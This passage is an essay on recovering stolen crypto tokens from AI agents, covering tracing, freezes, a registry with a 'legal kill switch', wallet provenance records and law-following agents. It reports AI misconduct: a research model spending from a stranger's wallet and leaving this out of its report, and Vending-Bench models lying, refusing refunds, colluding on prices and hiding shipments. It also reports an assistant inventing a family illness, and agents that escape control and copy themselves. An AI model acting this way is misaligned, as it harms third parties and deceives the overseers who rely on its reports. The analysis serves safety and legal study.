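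A bridge takes tokens on one ledger and pays out tokens on another, so neither ledger alone shows both halves of the exchange. An investigator can look for a payment of the same value at about the same time, but the amounts may not match. *Bridging the Opacity* (2026) gives an example from THORChain, which the Bybit thieves also used. Someone paid in 14.165 ether, and THORChain paid out 5.979506 and 8.185494 in separate transactions. The researchers could connect these payments because THORChain attaches notes and transaction numbers that link each payment out to the payment in.

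Without such identifiers, the investigator has to guess. In one of *LOCARD*'s tests, on transfers from Bitcoin to Ethereum, the agent's first choice was right 15% of the time, no better than a simple rule of thumb. The right answer was always among its first fifty choices. If the money crossed three such bridges and the errors were independent, the first choice would be right at all three only 0.3% of the time. Such guesses might still help an investigator decide where to look next, but they would not prove a claim to anyone's money.

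### Buyers, spent tokens and missing owners

A protected purchaser can defeat an owner's claim even when every transfer can be traced. Suppose a thief's agent steals 100 tokens and sells them at the market price 36 seconds later. The buyer's agent searches for reports of theft and finds none, because the victim has not noticed yet. Under Article 12, the American rules on tokens, the buyer and any later buyers probably take the tokens free of the victim's claim.

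The victim can still trace into the price the thief received. But the thief can use that money to buy something else in the next block, and the new seller may be protected too. The victim therefore has to keep up with the latest substitute, while everything the thief has already sold belongs to somebody else. Speed helps buyers because notice depends on what they could have learned before paying. If reports of theft take 30 minutes to appear, a buyer who pays sooner will usually seem honest.

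Computing time can be used up just as quickly. An agent with 75 stolen tokens could rent one machine at a token an hour for about three days, which might give the victim time to claim the unused credit. For the same 75 tokens, it could rent 750 machines for six minutes, and no credit would be left by the time she complained. The hosting company supplied the computing power in good faith, so it can probably keep the tokens. The victim may have a claim against the agent's principal for the benefit, or for anything valuable the agent produced, but the principal may be able to plead change of position.

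That claim also depends on finding the principal. Someone who opens a bank account has to show identification, but an agent can create a wallet key by itself. *The Agent Economy* presents this as an advantage because agents could trade without a human sponsor, and it accepts that nobody can sue them. It proposes using smart contracts, programs that hold a payment until agreed conditions are met, in place of courts. These could protect an agent's trading partners, but not someone whose tokens the agent stole, because that person never made a contract with it.

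Many thieves today eventually have to deal with a business that checks its customers' identities, because they want ordinary money. An agent that spends stolen tokens directly on computing power and data may never need to deal with such a business. The victim would then lose one of the few places where she might learn who was behind the theft.

### Freezes, holds and delays

A freeze by the stablecoin's issuer is one of the fastest remedies, and it doesn't require the victim to identify the thief. Tether (USDT) and Circle (USDC) can block an address from moving their tokens. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents using x402 and similar systems pay overwhelmingly in stablecoins. A company could therefore freeze most of the money agents now spend.

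Issuers have frozen more than $4 billion in USDT and $1 billion in USDC, according to *StableAML* (2026). But some freezes come too late. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) counts 2,418 blocked USDT addresses and 341 blocked USDC addresses, and some of those it examined held little or nothing by the time the issuer blocked them.

Thieves can also exchange stablecoins for assets such as ether, which no issuer controls. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (2026) follows 1,832 payments to scammers who trick people into sending money to the wrong address. Victims sent $81.7 million in USDT and USDC and only $12.2 million in ether. Most of the money that the researchers could see leaving the scammers' network left as ether, $47.7 million in all. An issuer therefore has to act before the exchange, which can happen within seconds.

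Some token operators can not only freeze stolen tokens but also destroy and replace them. Elem and Talmon report that after a theft in November 2025, the savings service Yearn worked with the issuer of a token called pxETH. The issuer destroyed 857.49 tokens in the attacker's wallet, worth about $2.4 million, and created the same number under Yearn's control. This resembled the enforcement of an order to return property, though no court had issued one.

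An exchange can hold a suspicious deposit before crediting it to the customer's account, and unlike most issuers, it usually knows who the customer is. A hold of a few hours leaves time for reports of theft to arrive. Holds don't help with tokens that never reach an exchange, and they depend on the exchange enforcing its own rules, which Bitkub failed to do in D'Aloia's case.

Delayed settlement gives the owner time to react before the tokens leave. Suppose a wallet containing $1 million makes every payment above $100 wait 24 hours, during which the owner can cancel it. A thief with the key could avoid the delay by making 10,000 payments of $100, so the wallet also needs a limit on total spending. If that limit is $1,000 an hour and the owner notices after six hours, she loses about $6,000. Most x402 payments are for a few cents, so neither restriction would affect them much. But these restrictions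 only work if the thief can't change them with the stolen key.

Automated tracing helps only if it leads to one of these actions. Software might find a stolen token in a second, but if the issuer's staff take 30 minutes to consider the request, the thief has time for another 150 steps.

### The cost of freezing the wrong wallet

Letting software freeze wallets without human approval would save those 30 minutes, but most of the freezes could be mistakes. Suppose the software checks a million wallets, of which 1,000 hold stolen tokens. If it flags 90% of those 1,000 and 0.5% of the rest, it freezes 900 wallets correctly and 4,995 wrongly, so about 85% of the frozen wallets belong to innocent people.

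Even a correct trace can lead to an unjust freeze. Suppose a translation business keeps $5,000 in its agent's wallet. A customer pays $40 in stolen tokens for a genuine translation, and the issuer blocks the whole wallet. The agent can't pay for hosting, so the business loses $300 in orders each day. After ten days it has lost $3,000 over a $40 payment that it was probably entitled to keep as a good-faith purchaser.

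Elem and Talmon offer a formula for deciding whether a blockchain service should have emergency powers of this kind:

Expected cost = *C* + Σ *p*(*T* × *D* + *B*)

*C* is the loss from having the power at all, since users may trust the service less. For each type of attack, *p* is its probability, *D* is its damage per minute and *T* is the time needed to stop it. *B* is the disruption to everyone else. Under this formula, if an attack takes $100,000 a minute, stopping it in 30 minutes instead of 75 saves $4.5 million.

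However, Elem and Talmon treat the disruption as a single shock, so *B* stays the same however long a pause lasts. That may be reasonable when a whole service stops for one to three hours, but it does not fit the translation business, which loses another $300 every day. A designer who used the formula for freezes of individual wallets would underestimate the cost of slow appeals.

The owner of the wallet usually bears that cost. When an English court grants a freezing injunction, the claimant normally has to promise to compensate the defendant if the court should not have granted it. An issuer that acts on its own authority makes no such promise, and Circle's terms reserve its right to block addresses. The issuer can also keep earning interest on the reserves behind the frozen tokens. It faces public criticism if it fails to freeze the proceeds of a famous theft, whereas the translation business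 may not be able to afford a lawsuit over $3,000. An issuer therefore has more reason to avoid freezing too little than too much.

It is hard to know how many freezes are mistaken. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* compares a filtered set of 1,990 blocked USDT addresses with public records, and connects about 7% of them to a public case: 26 to the US sanctions list and another 121 to court cases. The other freezes may also have been correct, since police requests are often confidential and the researchers may have missed cases in other countries. But an owner who does not know the reason for a freeze will find it hard to challenge the freeze.

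Broader measures disrupt more people. When validators halted BNB Chain during a theft in 2022, they also stopped the transactions of people who had nothing to do with the theft.

### Tracing as fast as agents pay

One could object that all this makes token theft sound harder to investigate than it is. A robber who spends a bag of banknotes leaves almost no record of where they went. The Bybit thieves had the resources of a state, but investigators could still follow most of the money two months later. The record also stays on the ledger, where better tools can examine it later. *ConneX* (2025), for example, describes a tool that matches transfers across bridges and led its researchers to an address that had received $1 million in USDC from the Bybit theft.

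AI agents could also respond much faster than human victims. In the doubling example, the number of wallets doubles every 12 seconds. A victim's agent that notices the theft after 12 seconds has two wallets to pursue. After one minute there are 32, and after two minutes 1,024. If the agent could alert every issuer and exchange within the first minute, the thief's speed would matter much less. Buyers' agents could receive the same alert, and anyone who bought the tokens afterwards would have notice of the claim.

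This argument is persuasive about finding tokens, but a thief can spend them without anyone's permission, while a freeze requires somebody to decide that a theft took place. The ledger alone cannot settle that. If issuers froze tokens automatically after every alert, a dishonest customer could buy a translation and then report the payment as stolen. Issuers could require a deposit from whoever raises the alert, to compensate the other side if the claim is false, but a victim whose wallet is empty may be unable to pay it.

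A short automatic hold might be a reasonable compromise. Suppose an alert freezes only the disputed $40 for an hour, and the freeze ends unless a human reviewer extends it. The translation business could keep using its other $4,960, and a false alert would do little harm. A thief who exchanged the tokens within the first 12 seconds would still escape the hold.

### Agents that nobody can switch off

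*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* is a review by the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, a group of researchers (announced in University of Bern, 2026). Allen and colleagues use the term "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" for agents that nobody can shut down and that may control cryptocurrency wallets. Someone might build one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might become one by escaping its restrictions and copying itself.

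The review points out that an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm, and that no operator can reverse a payment on a decentralised ledger. It therefore recommends controls that work while an agent is running. Caps on spending and on the number of transactions set limits in advance on what an agent can do. Circuit breakers suspend its permissions if it suddenly spends unusually fast or departs from its declared behaviour.

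These controls, such as the $1,000 hourly limit in the example, would restrict how much a thief could take from a victim's wallet. They would not restrict the thief's own wallet, because he would have no reason to install them there. Preventing an unstoppable agent from spending what it had stolen would require controls in the tokens or in the services it uses. The review leaves open how anyone could detect and shut down such an agent when no single party can intervene.

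Allen and colleagues also explain why financial regulation may not reach these agents. US rules apply mainly to businesses that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, while an agent with its own keys can pay other agents directly. Prosecutors have treated people who maintain mixing services as operators of a business, but if an agent pays for a service, sets it up and runs it, they ask, "who is the operator?" Allen and colleagues leave the question open, and a victim looking for someone to sue would face it too.

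The threat is still partly hypothetical. The review cites tests in which AI models copied themselves on a local machine but could not complete the whole process on outside servers, partly because they struggled with identity checks. That evidence may already be out of date. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites an October report from Anthropic that models may be able to replicate without access to a data centre.

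### The "legal kill switch"

*Law at the Speed of AI*, which appeared in November 2026, proposes registering every AI agent and linking it to an identified person or company. The public register would not name that person or company, but the registrar could disclose the name when the law required, so that a victim would have someone to sue.

Each registered agent would carry a digital credential and a set of rules in both ordinary language and code. Software called a "legal interlock" would check each act covered by the rules before the agent performed it. The interlock could allow the act, refuse it, refer it to a human, or send it to a central system with more information.

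If an agent broke its rules, the system could revoke its authority. This would invalidate its credential and those of any agents working under it, and other registered participants would refuse to deal with them. Blycha and colleagues call this a "legal kill switch". The system would record when the agent lost its authority and when it actually stopped, so a court could see what happened in between.

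For stolen tokens, the main benefit of revocation might be notice. Suppose a revocation takes one minute to reach everyone in the system. The thief's agent could create 32 wallets in that time, but a registered buyer who dealt with the agent after that minute would struggle to claim good faith. Whether a revocation would also count as notice to outsiders depends on legislation that does not yet exist.

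Revoking an agent's authority does not return what it took. Someone would still have to trace tokens that had entered a mixer, and computing time the agent had already used would still be gone. Honest buyers who paid before the revocation would still be protected.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Participants outside the system can ignore it, and an agent that copies itself without registering is constrained only when it deals with someone who checks. For most acts, the system would detect a disagreement between two parties' interlocks only afterwards. Requiring both sides to approve an act beforehand would be safer but slower. The claim that the system would prevent certain failures by design still needs a formal specification and an account of how attackers might defeat it. Simulations are under way, but the researchers have not yet published results or measured how much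 delay the checks would add.

That delay could determine whether people use the system for small payments. A tenth of a second would hardly matter when an agent buys a company's monthly supply of computing power, but an agent that makes 10,000 purchases one after another would wait nearly 17 minutes in total. Its principal might prefer sellers who do not check registration, and an unregistered thief could spend stolen tokens with those sellers.

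## Building rules about past acquisition into AI agents

Registration and freezes restrain an agent from the outside. A developer can also build rules about acquisition into the agent, through its training or the wallet software it pays with.

### Why the final balance is not enough

Suppose an agent earns 100 tokens by translating documents in one sequence of states, Γ₁, and steals 100 tokens in another, Γ₂. As with the two wallets compared at the start, both sequences end in the same state *s*, so the reward V(*s*) is the same for both. More training on that reward cannot teach the agent to distinguish them.

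The agent may even get more reward for stealing the tokens than for earning them, because developers often discount later rewards, for example by 1% per step. If the translations take 50 steps and the theft takes one, 100 earned tokens are worth 100 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5, at the start, while 100 stolen tokens are worth 99.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an AI model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The instructions tell the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. A model that makes an extra $50 because its supplier forgot to charge for some goods gets the same score as one that negotiates $50 off the price.

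Developers can also base rewards on actions, and penalise the agent when it drains the wallet. This works only if software can recognise the theft as it happens, so it fails when a customer pays with tokens that are discovered three days later to be stolen. It also cannot teach an agent when to give something back. If an agent holding 100 tokens sends 40 to an address, it may be repaying a mistaken payment or falling for a scam. The state and the action are the same in both cases, and only the earlier transfers show which it is.

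The public ledger is part of the present state of the world, and it shows the transfer from the stranger's wallet. But a reward that uses the ledger already depends on a record of the past, so the practical question is what that record should contain.

### Rewards that depend on the past

Computer scientists call a reward Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) credits Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove with extending the standard model in 1996 to rewards that depend on the entire history. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) defines the reward as a function R(Γ) of every state so far, and the agent's choice of action can depend on all of them too. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) suggests that tasks with non-Markovian rewards may be more common in practice than those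 with Markovian ones.

Going through the whole history at every step would be slow, so researchers often compress it into a small memory. A reward machine is a device with a fixed number of internal states, which changes state when certain events happen. A very simple one for mistaken payments needs two:

- In state *q*₀, the agent holds nothing that belongs to anyone else. Sending 40 tokens to a stranger scores −1.
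- A mistaken payment of 40 tokens moves the machine to *q*₁. Sending the 40 tokens back now scores +1 and returns the machine to *q*₀.

The reward depends on history, but it can be calculated from the present state *s* and the reward machine's state *q*. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) explains that the pair (*s*, *q*) restores the Markov property for the task the machine describes. Standard training methods can therefore use this pair.

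This works only if the memory keeps everything the rule depends on. A machine with two states cannot record how much the agent owes or to whom, so a real wallet needs something closer to a set of accounts. Like most of this research, *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* assumes that the agent has not been told the reward rule and must discover it by experiment. By contrast, courts have at least roughly stated the rule for stolen tokens, and the hard part is observing the facts, such as whether the owner consented.

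### A provenance record for a wallet

A provenance record is a stored account of where each asset came from and on what legal basis. It can serve as the history *h* in the pair (*s*, *h*). In one simple design, the wallet software keeps a separate line for each receipt, with the amount remaining and four other fields.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | The sending address, the time, and the person behind the address if known |
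| Legal basis | A sale, gift, loan or court order, with the supporting document, or "none found" |
| Known claims | Who claims the tokens, why, and when the agent learned of the claim |
| Disputed share | The fraction of the tokens left on the line that open claims cover |

Four rules update the record.

- *Receiving.* The software adds a line and leaves the others alone. If a customer reports paying 200 tokens on an invoice for 20, the disputed share of that line becomes 90%.
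- *Mixing.* The lines stay separate even though the tokens are interchangeable. If the agent moves part of its balance to another wallet, the same proportion of every line goes with it.
- *Spending.* When the agent pays *w* out of a balance of *B*, each line's amount *a* falls to *a*(1 − *w*/*B*), as under the rolling charge. The software copies the deducted amounts into a new record for whatever the agent bought.
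- *Returning.* Tokens that go back to a claimant come off her line alone, and her claim falls by the same amount.

Here is the running example, with one extra step at the end.

| Event | Left of the stolen 40 | Left of the other 60 | Left of the earned 30 | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen tokens arrive | 40 | – | – | 40 |
| Tokens arrive from another source | 40 | 60 | – | 100 |
| Agent rents computing power for 75 | 10 | 15 | – | 25 |
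| Agent earns tokens | 10 | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| Agent returns tokens to the victim | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 |

Suppose the victim reports the theft just after the agent earns the 30. Until then, the first line shows an unfamiliar address, no legal basis and no claims. An agent that set unexplained payments aside would not have spent these tokens, but this one did. The report raises the disputed share of that line to 100%, so the victim's claim covers 10 of the 55 tokens in the wallet. It also covers 40% of the computing power, because 30 of the 75 tokens spent on it were hers. If the agent has used 50 tokens' worth of computing power, her claim covers 10 of the remaining 25. After the agent returns the 10 tokens from the wallet, she can claim another 10 tokens' worth of unused computing power. For the last 20 tokens, she has only a personal claim against the principal, who may have a defence.

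The software needs a separate rule for returns. Otherwise, it would treat the return as ordinary spending, attribute only 1.8 of the 10 tokens to the victim, and record another 8.2 of hers as still in the wallet.

The software should also keep the original dated list of transfers. These figures follow the rolling charge, but a court might use another method. First in, first out would give the victim nothing from the wallet, while presuming that a wrongdoer spends his own money first would give her 25 tokens. The agent could not calculate either amount from a record that stored only "18% disputed". Until somebody settles which method applies, the agent could return the 10 tokens and hold another 15.

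A developer who wants to use the record in training still has to choose a formula. Before the return, subtracting the disputed tokens in the wallet gives 55 − 10 = 45, while subtracting the victim's whole claim gives 55 − 40 = 15. The first formula is closer to what the victim can claim from the wallet, but it is a bad reward because renting computing power cut the deduction from 40 to 10. An agent trained on it would learn to spend stolen tokens quickly. The second formula doesn't create that incentive, at least for thefts that are discovered.

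The agent should not write the record itself. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its research models had used a stranger's wallet without permission to pay fees on Sepolia, a test network for Ethereum. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says Research Model Used a Wallet Without Permission on Sepolia* (2026), the model checked 362 addresses, found one with funds, and did not mention this in its final report. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* adds that the model had written a script to look for accounts whose seed phrases were public. Test tokens are normally worthless, so the loss was probably trivial. But the design above would miss a case like this, because when an agent pays directly from a stranger's wallet, the tokens never enter its own wallet and its record shows nothing wrong. To catch it, the software would have to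 track every key the agent uses.

### Labels on information

A wallet's record can use proportions, but they mean little for information, because one line in a thousand-page file can supply an agent's whole answer. Computer scientists instead use information-flow control, in which they attach labels to data and determine which labels anything derived from it should carry. Under the traditional rule, an output carries the labels of all its inputs, much as the poison method marks every coin in a mixture as stolen.

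The rule quickly becomes useless with a language model, because everything in the model's context counts as an input to whatever it writes. Suppose the bidding agent that opened a rival's file on Tuesday also writes a summary each evening and reads it the next morning. Tuesday's summary carries the "rival's file" label, so everything the agent writes on Wednesday does too, including Wednesday's summary. On Thursday the agent reads that summary, and the label spreads to unrelated work such as the translation of a restaurant menu.

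To limit this spread, Siddiqui and colleagues proposed in 2024 keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. If the model produces much the same answer without the rival's file, the file's label is removed. This test would remove the label from the menu. It is less reliable for a bid, because the rival's price may already have shaped notes that seem untainted.

FIDES, a design that Microsoft researchers described in 2025, can hide labelled data from the main model. The main model can still pass a hidden file to a tool, but can't read its contents. If a task requires a fact from the file, the main model can send a second model a narrow question, such as one with a yes or no answer.

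CaMeL, from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich in the same year, separates the two jobs more strictly. One model writes a program from the user's request without seeing any outside documents. Another extracts values from the documents but cannot take actions. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks it before the agent sends or pays anything. Labels therefore stay on particular values instead of spreading to the whole conversation. This makes the agent less flexible, because it often needs to read a document before it can decide what to do next.

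These systems mainly guard against leaks and against hidden instructions in web pages, so their labels mean something like "secret" or "untrusted". A developer would have to add labels for legal claims and rules for removing those labels. Some removals would be easy to automate. For example, the news of the supplier's price cut could lose its label on Friday, when the supplier announces the cut to everyone. It is much harder to decide whether three months and a meeting between lawyers have broken the connection.

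### Agents designed to follow the law

A record or label helps only if the agent acts on it. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed designing AI agents to refuse illegal acts even when those acts would benefit their principals. They argued for this most strongly in high-stakes uses such as government. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates their argument from agency law. The rules on human agents developed on the assumption that agents must obey the law themselves and are liable for breaking it, which helps prevent principals from "unjustly benefitting" at other people's expense. If a principal can replace a human with software that has no such duty, that protection disappears, but designing the software to obey the law would restore some of it.

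Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that an agent's loyalty has limits, because a principal's authority never overrides the law. They also find that computer science has concentrated on the relationship between an agent and its user and neglected the third parties the agent deals with. The victim of a theft or a mistaken payment is usually a third party, so an agent can serve its user perfectly while keeping money that belongs to someone else.

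Developers can build in such limits in at least two ways. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) rejects managing software through incentives and penalties as if it were a human agent. It favors alignment training and application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of requests that one program accepts from another. A payment API could block any transfer of disputed tokens except back to the claimant, whatever the agent had decided. For cases the programmers foresaw, that is more dependable than training. Training may help with the others, such as a leaked key that no API controls. Kolt argues that monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret, which is a reason to want both.

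Later work calls the wider field legal alignment. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) defines this as "designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles, and methods". Kolt argues that agents are already subjects of law in practice, whether or not they are legal persons, because their conduct either complies with the law or doesn't. He notes that two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, refer to the risk of a model doing something that would be theft if a human did it. A developer can use the same comparison without deciding whether software can have a guilty mind.

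The comparison has limits, though. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Kolt, Nicholas Caputo and colleagues, warns that intent and similar concepts do not transfer easily to AI systems, and that some conduct is harmless when humans do it but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. Overpayments may be an example. Nobody sues a shopkeeper over an extra cent, but if an agent keeps an extra cent on each of 100,000 payments a day, its principal gains $1,000 a day. Because no single customer has a claim worth bringing, an agent designed only to avoid lawsuits would keep the money.

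### What software can calculate

Most of the doctrines require both calculation and judgement, so programmers cannot simply automate some and leave others to lawyers.

| Doctrine | What software can calculate | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nemo dat rule | Whether the recorded chain of ownership has a gap | Whether a later buyer acted in good faith |
| Tracing | The victim's share under each method | Which method applies |
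| Unjust enrichment | The payment minus the amount due | Whether the recipient spent the excess honestly |
| Disgorgement | Receipts minus listed expenses | Which expenses were legitimate, and how much profit the wrong produced |
| Fruit-of-the-poisonous-tree rule | Which files the agent opened before reaching a conclusion | Whether the connection is too weak to matter |

A programmer could try to turn good faith into a rule, for example by making the agent refuse any offer more than 30% below the market price. Thieves would then price stolen goods 29% below market. Courts use a vague standard partly because people can plan around a precise one. A language model can apply a vague standard, but a seller might persuade it with a plausible story about needing cash today. A sensible compromise is to use precise rules to decide when the agent should stop and ask, and leave the decision about good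 faith to a person. The 30% rule does less harm if it is only one of several reasons for asking, and if sellers don't know the figure.

### What agents do when they can keep a wrongful gain

Vending-Bench gives some evidence of how models behave when nothing in the score discourages wrongful gain. Each model runs a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day for the location. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and deals with customers who want refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it. In the arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email one another.

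Andon Labs published the most detailed results in September 2026, in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, which covers six solo runs of each model and four arena games. The table adds three earlier models.

| Model | Average final balance, solo | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it was never charged for; sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
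| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion about thirty times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Colluded on prices; lied to customers about refunds |

Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. For instance, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the resulting figures were its old distributor's prices. If the supplier agreed to a discount because of this false claim, the saving was a gain from deception.

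Refunds were a problem throughout 2026. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6, tested early in the year, offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Models are scored on their final balance, which refunds reduce, so they have a reason to refuse them.

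The record on price agreements is less consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, refused to collude, saying that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its recent predecessors, but that when it refused, it seemed to do so from fear of the consequences. In one run it considered whether it would "get reported for" colluding, decided it probably wouldn't, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the models were equally prone to collude.

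Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later proposed it anyway. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The company speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the conduct rather than how much harm it does. If so, developers who penalise only the wrongs they detect may be teaching models to care more about detection than harm.

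GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest balance, so dishonesty was not necessary to win. The models also often identify their setting as a simulation. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer, reasoning that customers were "part of the simulation anyway", so it might behave better with real people, or it might only be more careful.

Losses might matter as well as the prospect of profit. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) gave agents small businesses to manage and observed how they responded to losses over 58 runs. Bankruptcies were common, and financial pressure could change which tools the agents chose. When offered illicit ways to recover the losses, such as dark-web services, agents often took them.

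Agents also misbehave when they are pursuing money for a user instead of a score. In Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim period had closed. They could browse the live web, but simulated recipients answered their messages. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to a member of parliament's office, which was a nuisance but not obviously a wrong. Fable 5.1 falsely told organisations that the illness of the user's mother explained the late request. If the train company had paid because of that story, it could probably have reclaimed the £350 from the user, who may not have known what her assistant had said.

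Among these tests, the September vending runs come closest to showing whether models return what they receive by mistake. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that its suppliers had not charged for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Researchers could test this more directly by crediting an agent with money it was not owed and recording whether it spent, reported or returned it. They could vary the amount, the chance that the payer would notice, and whether the money counted towards the score. They should include some false claims for repayment, since an agent that sends money to anyone who asks would otherwise get a perfect score.

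### Objections to building the rules in

Strangers can send stolen tokens to a wallet without its owner's permission. In August 2022, after the US government sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash, somebody used it to send small amounts of ether to celebrities' wallets. Suppose an attacker sends one stolen token to each of 1,000 wallets that hold 10,000 tokens apiece. If the agents' software uses the poison method, those 1,000 stolen tokens can make about ten million tokens unusable. If the software records each receipt on a separate line, only the stolen tokens are in dispute, and each agent can move one token to a separate address and keep using the rest. Agents could also ignore trivial amounts, provided they add up everything from the same theft. Otherwise a thief could send 40 tokens in 400 payments of 0.1, each small enough to be ignored.

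A rule that depends on what the agent knows also seems to reward agents that avoid finding out. Marking tokens in the record as either "checked, no claims found" or "not checked" can reduce this problem. Above a certain value, the software could treat unchecked tokens as disputed, much as courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Below that value, agents would still benefit from not checking, but checks on five-cent payments are rarely worth their cost.

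The objection about mistakes is more serious. An agent that returns property on its own judgement may send it to the wrong person, and a blockchain transfer usually can't be reversed. Fraudsters would learn to write, "Those tokens were stolen from me. Please return them to this address." Andon Labs found Opus 4.8 less deceptive than the models before it, but Opus 4.8 also wired about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, so an agent that behaves decently may still judge claims badly. The remedy, as with unexplained payments, is to let agents hold disputed tokens on their own but return them only with the principal's approval or a court order. A false claim could still tie up a business's money for months, but the principal can release held tokens later, whereas she may never recover tokens sent to a fraudster.

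The record lists known claims rather than every past wrong. Some critics will object that almost every holding has a wrong somewhere in its past, so a consistent agent could accept nothing. Listing only known claims avoids this problem, which tracing software can produce. In one of the Cambridge tests, the haircut method connected a single theft to 93% of bitcoin addresses. Limitation periods and good-faith purchases also end many old claims in law, and software can stop searching once it reaches a purchase that clearly had that effect. It is fair to criticize the law for leaving some victims of old wrongs with nothing, but a wallet program is a poor place to correct that.

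Finally, ownership laws differ between countries. A good-faith buyer of stolen tokens owns them in Scotland but perhaps not in England. A record that stored only "good title" could be wrong once the tokens crossed the border, so it should store the facts that different laws use, such as the price, the date, the place and the checks the buyer made. Software can then apply whichever law governs. Telling the agent to follow the strictest law would not help, because stricter rules for buyers favour earlier owners. If a Scottish buyer and an English victim both claim the same 40 tokens, giving them to either may wrong the other. The principal can ask a court to choose between them, and the agent should keep the tokens untouched until the court decides.
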